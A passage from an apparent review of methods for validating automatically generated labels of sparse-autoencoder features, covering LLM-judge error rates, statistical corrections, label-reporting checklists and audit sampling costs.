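*SAE-Xplainers* (2026) applies a similar idea to features of a climate model, but describes the features with rules instead of sentences. It pairs corresponding rules from three runs and measures the average Jaccard distance (one minus the Jaccard index) between them.

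Agreement among explainers doesn't prove that a label is right. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use agreement among three explainers as a sign of reliability, much as social scientists compare the work of several coders. They acknowledge that the explainers may share biases, so they also check whether three different scores agree. If all three explainers see the same ten unrepresentative excerpts, they may well agree on a wrong label.

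### How often is the judge wrong?

Researchers usually justify an automatic judge by comparing it with people. In *RouterInterp* (2026), two people and a language model labelled each example without seeing one another's answers. The model agreed with the two people about as well as they agreed with each other. The paper reports no significant difference, but a study this small could easily miss a real difference.

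*From Input to Output* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with one researcher on 38 of 40 features (95%) and with another on 37 (92.5%). A 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from about 84% to 99%, so the judge could still plausibly be wrong about one feature in seven.

A high rate of agreement can also hide many missed cases. *C²R* (2026) validated GPT-5-mini as a judge with a 97.3% match rate and a correlation of 0.74 with human answers. Suppose both figures describe the same yes-or-no decisions, and the judge and the humans answered "yes" equally often. The two figures are then consistent only if about 5.5% of the answers were "yes", which means that the judge missed about a quarter of the cases that humans accepted. A judge that always answered "no" would have matched the humans 94.5% of the time. This is why a report should give two error rates:

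- *Sensitivity* is the share of texts to which the label really applies that the judge accepts.
- *Specificity* is the share of texts to which it doesn't apply that the judge rejects.

A second judge is an imperfect check on the first. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people and five language models tried to find the example that didn't belong among a feature's examples. Across 56 features, the models' accuracies correlated with human accuracy at 0.64 to 0.84, while some pairs of models correlated at around 0.9. The models may share mistakes that people don't make, but chance also lowered the human correlations more, because people judged only 10–20 sets of examples per feature and the models judged 100.

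A judge may also ignore the explanation it is supposed to test. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), language-model judges were given explanations of a classifier's behaviour and asked to predict its ratings of film reviews. The researchers chose the reviews so that the classifier was wrong about half of them. The judges matched the classifier's answers only 45–53% of the time. But even without an explanation, they matched the reviews' true sentiment over 90% of the time, which suggests that they were rating the reviews themselves. A simple control for feature labels is to run the judge with the label left blank, since any score it then gets comes from the test or the judge's own assumptions.

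Testing a label on few sequences adds further uncertainty. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, scores each label on 14 sequences, ten of them random. If the judge gets 12 right, the 95% confidence interval for that label's accuracy runs from about 0.60 to 0.96. Averaging over many features gives a usable score for a whole SAE, but 14 sequences are too few to estimate a single label's accuracy precisely.

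### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

Suppose a judge decides that "legal language" applies to 1,400 of 10,000 random passages, or 14%. If its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.95, some of those passages are false alarms, and the judge has missed some real cases. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

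true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here the result is (0.14 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.09/0.85, or about 10.6%. At that true rate, the judge would correctly accept 9.5% of all passages (90% of 10.6%) and wrongly accept another 4.5% (5% of the remaining 89.4%), which add up to the original 14%. With these error rates, the judge overstates any true rate below one-third and understates any rate above it.

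The correction depends heavily on the assumed error rates. If the specificity were 0.86 instead of 0.95, false alarms alone would produce the observed 14%, and the label might not apply to any passage. The analyst therefore needs to have people check some of the judge's answers, and the confidence interval must include the uncertainty from that check.

Suppose people check 100 passages to which the label applies and 100 to which it doesn't, and the judge gets 90 of the first group and 95 of the second right. The table compares three 95% intervals for the share of passages containing legal language.

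| Assumption | Interval |
|---|---|
| The judge makes no errors | 13.3–14.7% |
| We know its error rates exactly | 9.8–11.4% |
| We estimate its error rates from 200 checks | 4.4–14.5% |

Only the last interval, which uses Lee and colleagues' formula, accurately represents the uncertainty. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that judging more passages can't remove the uncertainty from the human check. It also shows that the uncertainty grows as sensitivity + specificity − 1 gets smaller, because the formula divides by this number.

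Almost all of the uncertainty in this example comes from the specificity, so it would be better to check more passages without legal language. A random sample of 200 would contain about 179 such passages and 21 with legal language, and would shorten the interval by almost a fifth. But the 10,000 automatic judgements would then add almost nothing, because the corrected estimate would have a margin of about 4.2 percentage points, compared with 4.3 from the 200 human answers alone.

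Another method, prediction-powered inference, uses the human answers to estimate the judge's average error directly, and would reduce the margin to about 3.3 points. Lee and colleagues warn that it can be biased if the human-checked texts differ systematically from the rest, for example because the label applies to a larger share of them. Their own method accounts for such differences, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets of texts.

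Very small checks are risky. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) simulates checks of 20, 100 and 200 items from a set of 2,000. In our example, a random sample of 20 would contain about two passages with legal language, and 11% of samples would contain none, leaving no way to estimate the judge's sensitivity. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that corrected estimates can be unstable when few items are checked, especially if the judge is weak. Error rates may also not carry over from one label to another, since a judge that detects legal language reliably may detect irony poorly.

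Rare labels need a different approach, in which people check the flagged passages directly. If a label really applies to 0.3% of passages, the judge in our example would flag 5.3% of them, and 95% of those flags would be false.

The human answers are sometimes wrong too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) compared an agent's explanations with published ones. Earlier researchers had described one part of a Pythia model as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. So at least two people should check each item independently, and the report should state how often they agreed.

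### Scoring labels without a judge

Mercorio, Pallucchini and colleagues (2025), in *SFAL*, avoid the judge by testing whether features with similar labels also fire together. Their method has three steps:

1. Convert every label to a list of numbers with an embedding model, and find the features whose labels are most similar to the one being scored.
2. Find the features that fire most often in the same 256-token chunks of text. The measure is the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to two yes-or-no variables.
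3. Compare the two rankings. The score is close to 1 if they agree and close to 0 if they don't.

Four experts rated how well labels from Gemma and Llama SAEs fitted their features' strongest activations. For Gemma, the ratings correlated with SFAL at up to 0.66 and with fuzzing at 0.47. For Llama, they correlated with SFAL at no more than 0.56 and with fuzzing at 0.59. SFAL took two hours on one graphics processor, while fuzzing the Gemma features cost about $100.

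The comparison may favour SFAL. The researchers chose the labels to cover the full range of SFAL scores, which tends to raise SFAL's correlation with the ratings, but did not do the same for fuzzing. The highest figures also come from trying six versions of the embedding step.

A more basic limitation of SFAL, which Mercorio and colleagues acknowledge, is that features can fire together without having similar meanings, as features for a verb and its object can. A label's score also depends on the labels of neighbouring features, so a correct label could score badly if those labels are wrong. SFAL is therefore better suited to finding suspicious labels in a large catalogue than to measuring how accurate a particular label is.

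### What to report for one label

The table shows a possible report for an invented feature that fires on contracts.

| Item | Example | Cost | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and alternatives | "Contract wording" (7 of 10 runs), "legal language" (2), "warranties" (1) | Low | Other labels may fit equally well |
| Corpora | Probing: web passages; reference: passages from the same source on which the feature doesn't fire | None | The label may hold only for one kind of text |
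| Firing rate | 0.8% of passages | None | A balanced test can't show the precision |
| Effect size | Recall 0.75 (0.68–0.81), with one passage per document | Low | The association may be real but weak |
| Candidates searched | 10 labels for each of 32,768 features | None | The label may have won by chance |
| Correction | Best label rescored on new documents | Low | The score is probably too high |
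| Score at the natural base rate | Precision 0.67, F1 0.71 | High | The label may be much too broad |
| Judge's errors | Sensitivity 0.92; people checked every flagged passage | High | The score has an unknown error |
| Null-model scores (F1) | Shuffled label: 0.01; top 5% of similar random-network features: above 0.58 | Low for shuffling, high for random networks | A good score may not reflect training |
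| Agreement | 7 of 10 runs; F1 0.66 on court opinions | Moderate | Another run or corpus may give another label |
| Decision | Label given; the rule is to withhold it if F1 is below 0.3 or fewer than 5 of 10 runs agree | None | The program may label every feature, however poor the fit |

The precision comes from 20,000 new passages, each from a different document. The feature fired on 160 of them. People read all 160 and found that the label applied to 120, of which the judge had flagged 110, so the judge's sensitivity is about 0.92. People also read all the flagged passages on which the feature did not fire, and found that the label applied to 55. Dividing 55 by the sensitivity gives about 60, which includes an estimate of the passages the judge missed. The label therefore applies to about 180 passages in total, and the feature fired on 120 of them, so the precision is about 120/180, or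 0.67. This assumes that the judge misses the same share of passages whether or not the feature fires.

Some of these items take no extra work to report because the program already has the information. Leaving them out doesn't mean the label is wrong, but there is no good excuse for it. Omitting items that take a lot of work is more understandable, but it limits the conclusions the label can support. For example, without a comparison to random networks, a label may still describe which texts activate a feature, but it isn't evidence that the network learned the concept.

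*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* proposes a shorter checklist: the corpus, how the researchers chose the examples, the number of draws, the explainer, and a measure of stability. This is a reasonable minimum for comparing SAEs, but it omits the firing rate, the judge's error rates and a null-model score, so a label could meet every requirement and still be wrong on most of the texts it applies to. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more, including tests against null models, but doesn't specify a format for feature labels.

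### Leaving a feature without a label

Some features have no short description, or none that the available examples reveal. An explainer that has to label them anyway will produce a vague or overly specific label. The prompt in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* instructs the explainer to report when the pattern is unclear, but a language model may still give a confident answer. A numerical rule, like the one in the table, doesn't depend on the explainer's judgement.

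A report should also give the reason for withholding a label. The feature may have fired too rarely, different runs may have produced conflicting labels, or the label may have failed on new text. Kim and colleagues use the category "Noisy Activation" for features whose examples show no coherent pattern, and separate categories for labels that miss a shared context or a shared form, such as a word ending. A better prompt may help if the label missed the pattern, but noisy activation is a problem with the SAE. A feature without a label can still be useful. The feature that raised the probability of "she" and "her" had a clear effect on the output, although its inputs showed no clear pattern.

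Withholding labels makes a catalogue more accurate but less complete. Suppose a program labels 1,000 features and gets 600 right. If it withholds 300 labels and 75% of the other 700 are right, it has avoided 225 wrong labels and lost 75 correct ones. This is worthwhile for a safety monitor, where a wrong label could be dangerous, but perhaps not for someone looking for ideas to test. Reports should give the share of features that received a label alongside any average score, because a program could otherwise raise its score by labelling only the easiest features.

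### Is this practical for millions of features?

A full report for every feature may be too expensive, though rerunning the explainer isn't the main expense. At EleutherAI's July 2024 prices, writing one label for each of a million features cost $160 with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ten labels per feature would cost $1,600 or $34,000.

Testing labels at the natural base rate is much more expensive. Judging five excerpts per feature with GPT-4o mini cost $125 per million features, so judging 20,000 excerpts per feature would cost about $500,000. People can't feasibly check labels at this scale. At ten seconds per passage and 500 passages per feature, a million features would take about 1.4 million hours.

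A good compromise is to publish the inexpensive items for every feature and the full report for a random sample. If auditors examine 400 sampled labels and find that 60 are wrong, the error rate for the whole catalogue is about 15%, with an interval from 12% to 19%. The interval would be practically the same for ten thousand features or ten million, so a larger catalogue doesn't need a larger sample. At the prices above, the automatic part of this audit would cost about $200, and the human part would take about 560 hours. Fewer human checks would take less time but widen the interval.

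The sample used to estimate the share of bad labels must be random. In DECODE, experts classify a small set of features and a program extends their decisions to the rest. Three experts used it on 16,384 features in a case study. But the system is designed to recommend some features that are hard to classify, so the share of bad labels among the features the experts examined doesn't estimate the share in the whole SAE. Checking the program's decisions would require a separate random sample.

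An overall error rate, like a false discovery rate, may not hold for the labels that matter most. If 200 of a million features have labels about deception, a random sample of 400 will probably include none of them. Auditors can divide the catalogue by subject, firing rate or automatic score and take a random sample from each part. They should sample more from subjects that people are likely to search for, then reweight the results to estimate the overall error rate. The full report is worth the effort for a feature used in a safety monitor, because a sample of other features isn't enough to judge that feature's label.
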